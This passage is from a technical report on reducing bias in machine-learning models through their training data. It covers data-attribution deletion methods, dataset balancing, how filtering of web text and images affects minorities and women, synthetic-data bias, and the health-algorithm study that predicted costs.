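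The researchers estimate these numbers with a program called TRAK, which is similar in spirit to influence functions but compresses the gradients to save computation. They average its results over 100 models, each trained on half the data. The rest of the method is simple:

1. For each training record i, average τ over the validation photographs of each group g.
2. Combine the group averages into one score, giving more weight to groups on which the model has a higher loss ℓ:

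   Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ ÷ Σ exp(ℓ_g)

3. Delete every record with a negative score and retrain.

Suppose two groups have losses of 1.5 and 0.5, which give them weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If a record has an average τ of −0.02 for the first group and +0.03 for the second, its score is 0.73 × (−0.02) + 0.27 × 0.03, or about −0.007. D3M deletes the record, even though the record helps the better-served group more than it hurts the other.

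The table shows the percentage accuracy for the group with the least accurate predictions. The other tasks were recognising blond hair, telling water birds from land birds when most appear against their usual background (Waterbirds), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI).

| Method | Records that need group labels | Age | Blond hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
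| No remedy | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Random deletion | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Balanced sampling | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

On the age task, equalising the groups by random deletion would remove 30,000 of the 50,000 photographs. D3M removed about 10,000 and did better. It also needs group labels only for the small validation set, which helps because labelling a whole training set by sex or race is expensive and sometimes unlawful.

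AUTO-D3M, the version without group labels, looks for validation examples that depend on unusual training records and treats them as the neglected group. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that no method can solve this problem in general, since any set of misclassified people could count as a group. For MultiNLI, they also had to choose the relevant pattern by inspection. Zewe writes in *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy* that finding an unknown neglected group this way would still take some intuition about where to look.

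Many of the photographs that D3M flagged had wrong labels. For example, some young people labelled as grey-haired were platinum blond. Here the method is partly detecting faulty labels, so a developer could correct some of the flagged records instead of deleting them.

D3M would be much less useful to the hiring firm, because it depends on correct validation labels. If the firm took its validation set from the managers' decisions, the method would tend to keep records that help a model predict those decisions, including the wrongful rejections. It might delete the records of people in B whom the managers had hired, since these make the rejections harder to predict. Before using D3M, the firm would need a validation set with independently checked labels.

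Newer methods often lower the weight of harmful records instead of deleting them. A weight of zero is equivalent to deletion. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how deleting each record would change the loss on the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. It then reduces the weights of records whose removal would benefit the disadvantaged group more, while limiting the damage to accuracy. In tests of logistic regression on seven datasets with four measures of fairness, the version that sets a separate weight for each record cut the measured unfairness by more than half in 19 of the 28 combinations. Unlike D3M, IFFair needs group labels for all the training data.

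All these methods estimate the effect of deleting many records by adding up the effects of deleting each one. The sum can be wrong when similar records stand in for each other. If two employees have almost identical files, deleting either changes little, but deleting both may change a lot. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a correction for each pair of records and predicts the effect of removing groups much better than earlier influence methods. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which also studies the removal of groups, warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples. A firm could use the estimates to decide which old decisions to review, but it shouldn't accuse a manager of prejudice just because his decisions rank highly.

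### Cues that nobody labelled

Methods that balance a dataset can balance only what its labels record. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested how much this matters with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with the objects they contain. They trained models to recognise the objects, not people's gender.

They measured bias by what they call leakage. A second program, the attacker, predicts whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman using only the list of objects in it. If the attacker is trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Given COCO's true labels, the attacker was right 67.7% of the time, because men and women tend to appear with different objects. This rate is the dataset leakage. Model leakage is the attacker's success rate when it is given the recognition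 model's output instead.

The two rates aren't directly comparable, since a model makes mistakes and random mistakes hide information about gender. Wang and colleagues therefore added random errors to the true labels until they were as inaccurate as the model's output, and measured leakage again. They define bias amplification as

Δ = model leakage − dataset leakage at the same accuracy

They then deleted photographs until men and women appeared about equally often with every object. Exact equality was impossible, but no object appeared more than 1.08 times as often with one gender as with the other. They also tried a looser limit of two to one. The last column of the table gives mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the model finds each kind of object. A perfect score is 100.

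| Training set | Photographs | Leakage from true labels | Model leakage | Leakage at the same accuracy | Bias amplification | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22,826 | 67.72% | 70.46% | 60.53% | 9.93 | 58.23 |
| At most 2 to 1 | 15,473 | 56.77% | 64.45% | 54.72% | 9.73 | 56.21 |
| Nearly equal | 6,156 | 53.15% | 63.22% | 52.85% | 10.37 | 48.23 |

Full balancing removed nearly three-quarters of the photographs and lowered precision by ten points, but bias amplification stayed at about ten points. The result was similar for imSitu, a set of photographs of people doing things such as cooking. Balancing cut the set from 24,301 to 14,684 images, while amplification rose from 20.5 to 21.6 points and mean average precision fell from 41.0 to 34.6.

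Wang and colleagues think the cause is that unlabelled things in the photographs still correlate with gender. Suppose a dataset has as many pictures of men cooking as of women cooking. Children often appear in these pictures, so the model learns to treat a child as a sign of cooking. Across the whole dataset, children appear more often with women, so the model predicts cooking more often for women than for men. Researchers can't balance the pictures for children unless the children are labelled, and COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

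One of their other tests supports this explanation. They covered each person in the original COCO photographs with a black box that hid the face, body and clothes. The attacker still predicted gender correctly from the model's output 64% of the time, and amplification was still 5.3 points. Much of the information about gender therefore came from the rest of the scene, or perhaps from the shape of the box.

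Balancing did reduce how much the model's output revealed about gender, with model leakage falling from 70.5% to 63.2%. Amplification stayed the same because the benchmark fell by about as much. The measure may also exaggerate amplification, because the attacker was given yes-or-no labels for the dataset but detailed numerical scores for the model. Those scores can contain slight information about gender that would never change a decision. The loss of precision came at least partly from having fewer photographs, so a method that balances without deleting as many would lose less precision.

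Wang and colleagues had more success by changing the training procedure. They trained a second network to predict gender from the object-recognition model's internal calculations, while training the model to recognise objects and make those predictions less accurate. On the full COCO dataset, this cut amplification to 4.6 points, with an mAP of 56.4. Combining this with the balanced data cut amplification to 2.5 points but lowered mAP to 43.7.

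Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) tested the role of unlabelled cues in controlled experiments, reported in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. They trained networks to say whether a handwritten digit was low or high, and added a strip of red or blue noise that usually matched the answer. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, accuracy for the worst group was 38%. Balancing the training data for colour raised it to 84%. When they added a green cross whose position was related to both the colour and the digit, and again balanced only for colour, accuracy for the worst group was 56%. The cross, like the children in the cooking pictures, was a cue that had not been balanced.

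Balancing can also fail when one feature carries information about both the label and the factor being balanced. When the colour of the noise depended on both the digit and that factor, accuracy for the worst group was practically zero. Balancing helped only partly on real photographs. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where half of the women but only about 7% of the men are blond. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Further tests suggested that some other attribute was misleading the network.

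Schrouff and colleagues use the same weights as Kamiran and Calders, and prove that these weights change more than the link between group and label. In the hiring example, if the labels are wrong, half of each group is really qualified. Reweighting gives extra weight to the hired members of B, all of whom are qualified, and less weight to the rejected members, most of whom aren't. In the weighted records, 60% of B and 40% of A are qualified, so the weights have created a difference in ability that didn't exist.

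This kind of side effect arises when the features influence the label, as when a manager reads an application and then decides. It doesn't arise when the label determines the features, as when the digit someone means to write determines the shape on the page, provided that the only link between group and label is spurious. Because of this side effect, combining balancing with another remedy can also backfire. In some such cases, a penalty that makes the model's scores independent of group would work well on the original records, but on the balanced ones it could force the model to discard useful information about ability.

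### Balancing a billion captioned images

COCO is tiny by current standards, and deleting most of a small dataset is bound to do damage. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested balancing on a much larger scale by training more than 150 CLIP models on up to a billion image–text pairs from the web.

They distinguish two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one group, which they measured by showing a model 8,000 assorted photographs and comparing the average probabilities it gave to the labels "man" and "woman". The two probabilities should be equal for photographs that contain no evidence of gender, such as one of a teapot. They measured association bias, such as a link between men and piloting, by comparing how strongly the models linked each of many occupations to pictures of men and to pictures of women.

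Their balancing algorithm gives each image–text pair a weight q between 0 and 1, which serves as its chance of staying in the dataset. Let s be 1 if the pair shows or mentions a woman and 0 otherwise, let π be the desired share of women, and let y be 1 if it shows or mentions a particular occupation. The algorithm looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero:

average of q(s − π) ≈ 0, and average of q(s − π)y ≈ 0 for every occupation

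The first condition sets the overall share of women, and the second sets their share in each occupation. Suppose π is 0.5 and the data contain 80 pictures of female nurses and 20 of male nurses. If every picture has a weight of 1, the sum for nurses is 80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5 = 30. Reducing the weight of each picture of a female nurse to 0.25 makes the sum zero, and the sample will contain about 20 pictures of each gender.

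The whole procedure removed only about 10% of the pairs, whereas Wang and colleagues had to remove 73% of COCO. Most web images have nothing to do with gender and occupation, and the algorithm allows small differences to remain.

Balancing reduced both kinds of bias by statistically significant amounts. It didn't impair the models' ability to tell men from women, so they hadn't become less biased simply by ignoring gender. But considerable bias remained. In a later test, the researchers trained a newer type of model, SigLIP, on ten billion examples. They showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. With balancing, the gap between how often it chose each gender for the most skewed occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace portraits. The balanced model still chose one gender about 65% of the time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues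 conclude that balancing is worthwhile but can't ensure fair behaviour by itself.

They also tried to deal with the unlabelled cues. A model might link pilots with men even in balanced data, because cockpits resemble machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. The researchers asked a language model to suggest such proxies, including "computer" and "briefcase", and balanced the data for those as well. They report that this further reduced representation bias, but the difference from ordinary balancing was far from statistically significant. Balancing for proxies clearly made association bias worse in the models trained on a billion examples, probably because the algorithm can't satisfy all the conditions at once, so each added proxy loosens its control over the occupations. Labelling more cues, the obvious response to Wang and colleagues' finding, can therefore make some kinds of bias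 worse.

The timing of the balanced data matters too. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained some models on the original data and then the balanced data, and others in the reverse order. Representation bias depended mostly on whichever data came last, even if they made up only the final 10% of training. A short final phase of balanced training can remove much of a model's general preference for men, and a short final phase on unbalanced data can bring it back. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whatever the order. A company that briefly fine-tunes a downloaded model on balanced images should therefore expect a much smaller reduction in occupational stereotypes than in the general preference for men. The researchers recommend balancing the data from the start of training.

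The balanced CLIP models became slightly better at classifying images but worse at matching photographs to captions. Balancing had removed a disproportionate number of images of people, which are rare in the classification tests but common in the caption tests. The loss disappeared when the researchers used SigLIP and a dataset from which they had discarded poorly matched captions. In that setup, the right caption was among the model's top five choices for 87.1% of COCO photographs with balancing, compared with 86.0% without it.

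## Filtering web text and images for generative models

Balancing requires knowing which group each record concerns, and web pages rarely include that information. Developers of text and image generators therefore rely mainly on filtering, usually to remove pornography, abuse and gibberish rather than to treat groups equally. But a filter that discards more text by or about one group than another creates under-representation of its own.

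### How the filters work

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on language models and found eight filtering strategies. Most involve choosing sources, blocking words, scoring toxicity or scoring quality. Any of these methods could discard a harmless notice on a community website, such as "We're a gay and lesbian support group, and on Tuesday a nurse will answer your questions about safe sex."

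The choice of sources can exclude the notice before any program processes it. Google trained BERT, an early language model, only on Wikipedia and a collection of books. For WebText, OpenAI took only pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, and few posts like that link to local notices. Developers can also block whole websites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a filter based on about 3.7 million adult web addresses, taken from a blocklist that schools normally use to control internet access. The blocklist also covers some social networks, because their users can post adult material.

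A word blocklist removes every page that contains a listed word. The best-known list includes "sex", so it would remove a whole page because of a notice that uses the word. Longer pages are more likely to be removed. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and words occur independently, a page of n words is kept with probability 0.9999ⁿ, which is 96% for 400 words and 67% for 4,000.

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on comments that people have rated for insults, threats and obscenity. Perspective, a widely used classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores each text from 0 to 1, and the developer discards texts that score above a chosen threshold. Abusive comments often mention gay people, so a classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

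A quality classifier keeps pages that resemble a reference set, such as Wikipedia and published books. A simple version calculates

P(high quality) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ))

where xᵢ is how often word or phrase i appears on the page, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ is positive if the phrase is more typical of the reference set than of ordinary web pages. Encyclopedias seldom use "we" or "your", so those words would probably lower the notice's score.

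### Whose text the filters remove

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google used to train its T5 models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the pages its makers had removed. The raw English text contained 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks). Format rules, such as a minimum of five sentences per page, and other cleaning steps cut this to 198 billion, and a word blocklist cut it to 156 billion. The blocklist removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the tokens, which fits the expectation that long pages are the most likely to contain a blocked word.

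Much of what the blocklist removed was not obscene. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages by vocabulary, only 31% fell into clusters that were mainly sexual. Other clusters dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample of removed pages that the researchers read, most did contain the kind of material the blocklist was meant to catch, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

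The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A program trained on 60 million tweets assigned the dialect labels, and it may be less reliable on web pages. Some blocked words are also markers of dialect, including a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without giving offence.

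However, dropping the blocklist would not have made C4 representative. African American English made up only 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.1% before the blocklist was applied.

Blocklists also miss prejudice in polite language. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. About 73% were positive near "Jewish" and 66% near "Arab", and a model trained partly on C4 showed the same preference when it answered questions. The gap was smaller in articles from *The New York Times* and absent from those in Al Jazeera. Choosing sources might therefore weaken a particular association, but the researchers didn't train a model to test this, and they doubt that it could control many biases at once.

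Quality filters select text that resembles a reference set, so they can favour some groups' writing over others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, with Wikipedia, books and a copy of WebText as the reference set. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers, because a school's location can be matched with census data on its neighbourhood. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

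Each factor had a modest effect, but the effects add up. Take two public schools that are alike except for where they are. One is in a fully urban county, in a neighbourhood where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home is worth $800,000. The other is in a fully rural county, with 20% and $200,000. The researchers' regression predicts an average score about 11 percentage points higher for the first:

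0.069 + 0.059 × (0.60 − 0.20) + 0.010 × log₂(800,000 ÷ 200,000) ≈ 0.11

The regression explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Scores varied widely by topic, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than those about food. The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so their study shows whose writing is at risk of being filtered out but not how much losing it would harm a model's performance.

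### Seven filters on the same pages

Different filters can have opposite effects on the same group. Stranisci and Hardmeier found this when they ran seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, a public web archive, each with about 103,000 English pages from August 2024. They used a program to match names in the text to a database they had built, mainly from Wikipedia's sister project Wikidata, which records the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. The table shows the percentage of mentions of people that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

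| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Average mentions before filtering* | *85,276* | *15,272* | *22,185* | *5,292* |
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
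| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men, while the two quality filters did the reverse. Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise the losses for women, but judging by the table, these hardly changed the overall balance. Women accounted for only 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, so most of the imbalance was already there. Their share was 21.2% after the Shutterstock list and rose to 24.7% after the filter based on OpenWebText, a public copy of WebText.

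The averages don't show which women the filters removed. Among the Western women whom the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from removing pornography, as developers intend. Other removals look like mistakes. One of the most frequent matches on the Hatebase list was "married to", a phrase common in biographies. The most frequent matches on the Shutterstock list included "dick", which is also a man's name.

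The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged were also flagged by profanity-check. The quality filters kept a larger share of flagged sentences than of sentences overall, so developers can't rely on them to remove abuse. The Wikipedia version kept about 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The OpenWebText version kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

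These results cover only people well known enough to be in the database, most of whom are Western men. They concern the people a text names, whereas the studies of C4 and school newspapers looked mainly at who might have written it. A filter could pass a check on the people named and fail one on the likely writers, or the reverse, so a developer should run both checks on a sample of the discarded pages.

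### What a model loses

Making a language model less toxic can make it worse at handling harmless text by or about minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of detoxifying OpenAI's GPT-2. The method closest to filtering was to train the model further on comments that people had rated non-toxic. The others used toxicity ratings to steer or select the model's output.

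They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of the text's n words. If it gives every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before steering, perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

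Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to the toxicity labels. Raters unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so both the dialect and identity words become associated with toxicity in the labeled data. The study altered a finished model rather than filtering its original training data. But corpus filters often use classifiers trained on similar labels, so they probably make similar mistakes.

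*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) tested filtering by training 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two corpora. Removing text with high Perspective scores made the models generate less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. The loss remained even after fine-tuning each model on examples of toxic and harmless text. A company that builds a hate-speech detector on a heavily filtered model may therefore miss more of the abuse aimed at minorities.

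Heavy toxicity filtering also reduced general ability. With a threshold of 0.3, which left 61% of C4, the models did 2.7% worse on average at answering questions. With a threshold of 0.95, which left 98%, they did 0.2% better. Having less data doesn't fully explain this, because removing the *least* toxic 8% of pages improved question answering by 1.7% and produced the best recognition of toxic text.

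Removing the 9% of C4 that scored lowest for quality improved question answering by 2.5%. Quality filters also improved the recognition of toxicity by about 2%, but they made the models generate more toxic text, perhaps partly because quality and toxicity often go together. In the Pile, the other corpus in the study, books scored high on both, and a model trained without them produced less toxic text but was slightly worse at recognising it.

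A model may need some toxic text to learn to recognise toxicity, and that ability might also make its behaviour easier to correct. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on the same amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. It then tried several ways of detoxifying each version. The table compares the version trained without 4chan text with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is Perspective's rating, from 0 to 100, of the models' replies to a set of prompts, many of which target minorities. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

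| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.27 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
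| Medium steering | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

The version trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the other version at first but less toxic after every treatment. Strong steering damaged it more, so comparing the two at the same steering strength makes it look better than it is. Comparing treatments with similar losses is fairer. At a loss of about 2.85, toxicity was 8 with the 4chan text and 20 without it.

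Steering works by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way. This causes side effects if the direction overlaps with those of other concepts. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity and another concept have an overlap of 0.8, moving the activity one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the other concept's direction. In a tiny artificial network, the overlap for a rare concept shrank as the researchers added data about it. They also found that toxicity was slightly easier to detect in Olmo's internal activity after training on 4chan.

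In principle, a clearer separation between toxicity and identity could prevent the damage that Xu and colleagues found. But this remains a guess, because Li and colleagues measured side effects on general web text, not on African American English or text about minorities. The best proportion of toxic training text for a larger model is also unknown, and the benefit of steering shrank above 10%. Releasing the untreated model is risky, since anyone who downloads it gets the more toxic version. Still, the findings give developers a reason to test a toxicity filter together with the training that follows it, instead of assuming that cleaner text is better.

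### Filtering images

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how filtering out sexual and violent images made an image generator more biased against women. The company trained classifiers to recognise such images and set the filters to catch nearly all of them, because adding data later is easier than removing what a model has learned. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images did not break any rule.

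To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the original images and one on the filtered images. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, which may explain the difference. OpenAI suspected that the dataset showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

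To compensate, OpenAI reweighted the remaining images so that the kinds the filter had made scarce counted for more. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the original or the filtered dataset, and used the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight, rather than choosing by hand which groups to balance. An image with an 80% chance of coming from the original dataset gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

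Reweighting brought the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" down to about 1%, and the generator behaved much more like the unfiltered one. This undoes the bias that filtering added, but the unfiltered generator already favoured male CEOs. Reweighting also cannot restore a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely, because no examples are left to reweight. This would happen, for example, if the filter removed every photograph of breastfeeding.

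OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that for the next version the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. The finished system tended to produce people who looked white, young and female, so the new filters did not by themselves make its output balanced. OpenAI also had ChatGPT rewrite vague requests to specify a wider range of people.

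Even a filter that ignores content such as nudity can affect groups differently. Developers often remove near-duplicate images to save computing time or to stop a model from copying its training data. Slyman, Lee and colleagues, in *FairDeDup* (2024), describe a common method that clusters similar images and keeps only one from each set of near-duplicates. They used it to remove half of LAION-400M, the set of captioned web images in which Girrbach and colleagues measured a skew towards men. They then trained CLIP models on the full and reduced sets.

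Their alternative, FairDeDup, starts with descriptions of 110 combinations of traits such as age, gender and skin tone. For each set of near-duplicates, it finds the description that the images kept so far match least, then keeps the image in the set that best matches that description. The table shows the gap between groups, in percentage points, in how often the models recognised a person's occupation or role. For each pair of groups, it gives the average gap over 52 roles and the largest gap for any role.

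| Groups compared | Gap | All images | Ordinary removal | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine appearance | Average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| | Largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| | Largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| | Largest | 26.8 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
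| | Largest | 25.2 | 24.8 | 15.3 |

Ordinary removal widened both gender gaps, had mixed effects on skin tone and slightly narrowed the age gaps. FairDeDup outperformed ordinary removal on every measure except the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. The models' general accuracy barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect on gender. Many of the changes are about a percentage point or less, and FairDeDup relies on an existing CLIP model to judge who is in a picture, so it can inherit that model's biases. Still, a developer who already plans to discard half the images loses little by choosing more carefully which to keep.

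### What developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to repeat these checks. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed reports published up to about the end of 2024 and found no description of filtering for harmful content in those on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Mixtral. Google's report on Gemini mentions only safety filtering "based on our policies", and its report on Gemma briefly mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality text.

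C4's makers allowed others to recreate both the filtered and unfiltered versions, but by 2024 most developers kept their filtering programs and the results private. Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, was an exception. Its makers published their tools and tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. OpenAI was unusually specific about DALL·E 2, publishing the changes in caption words, but in its DALL·E 3 report it said that it had loosened the filters without saying by how much.

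A company choosing a model should ask the developer which word lists, classifiers and thresholds were used to filter the training text, and what share of the text in each dialect, and of the text mentioning each group, they removed. If the developer won't answer, the company can still test the finished model, but it will have trouble telling whether a fault came from the filter or from the original web pages.

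### Bias that passes the filter

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic text, meaning text written by other models. It can look much cleaner than web text, but Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that it can carry bias even when it never mentions the group concerned. They used deliberately biased models to write stories and computer code, then discarded every example that referred to the group, even indirectly. When they fine-tuned models from three open families on the rest, bias increased in all three families on a standard test of social stereotypes, usually more after training on stories than on code.

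Each example looked harmless by itself because the bias was in slight patterns across the whole dataset. A filter that judges one text at a time is poorly suited to detecting such patterns. Leininger and colleagues studied a milder case, German résumés in which word choice still revealed the applicant's gender after they had removed the names.

The models that wrote the text were deliberately biased, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary synthetic text has this effect. It does show that a dataset can be biased for or against a group that doesn't appear in it. Cho and colleagues found that a statistical screening method detected some but not all of the contaminated data. Before using synthetic text, a developer should find out which model wrote it and test that model for bias, then run the same test on its own model before and after training.

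## Correcting the labels instead of deleting the records

Balancing and filtering change which records a model learns from. Neither helps much when the right people are in the data but the label measures the wrong thing about them. The developer then needs a better label, which is much easier to find in some fields than in others.

### A health programme that predicted costs

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Unusually for outside researchers, they knew its inputs, scores and training label, and could compare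 them with patients' later medical records.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score for the next year. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

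Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Because a count of diagnoses leaves out conditions that doctors have not diagnosed, the researchers also checked blood pressure and laboratory tests. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

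The researchers then simulated an algorithm without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which no algorithm could fully predict, so 46.5% is a better measure of the size of the problem than of what a new algorithm could achieve.

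The cause was the label, each patient's total medical cost. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients' care went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients' care $34,059. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the cost records, though correct, understated Black patients' needs. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

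To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same features, each with a different label. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
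| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels seem reasonable, but the choice among them nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Human review had a much smaller effect, since 19.2% of the patients doctors enrolled were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

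The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the features and the training procedure but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the test counted illnesses and the new label partly measured health. The result also doesn't show whether any patient became healthier. Still, it is strong evidence that a developer can remove most of a large bias by changing only the label.

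Deleting or reweighting records would not have done this, and might have made matters worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, and their average costs were higher than White patients' because they were much sicker. A method that equalises labels between groups would therefore treat them as the favoured group. If 17.7% of the highest-cost patients were Black, Kamiran and Calders' formula would give each of those Black patients a weight of 0.119 ÷ 0.177, or about 0.67. Adding more Black patients would not help either, since their costs would be just as low for their level of illness. To delete the patients whose costs understated their needs, a developer would first have to measure need, and that measure would be a better label than cost.

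### Arrests as a measure of crime

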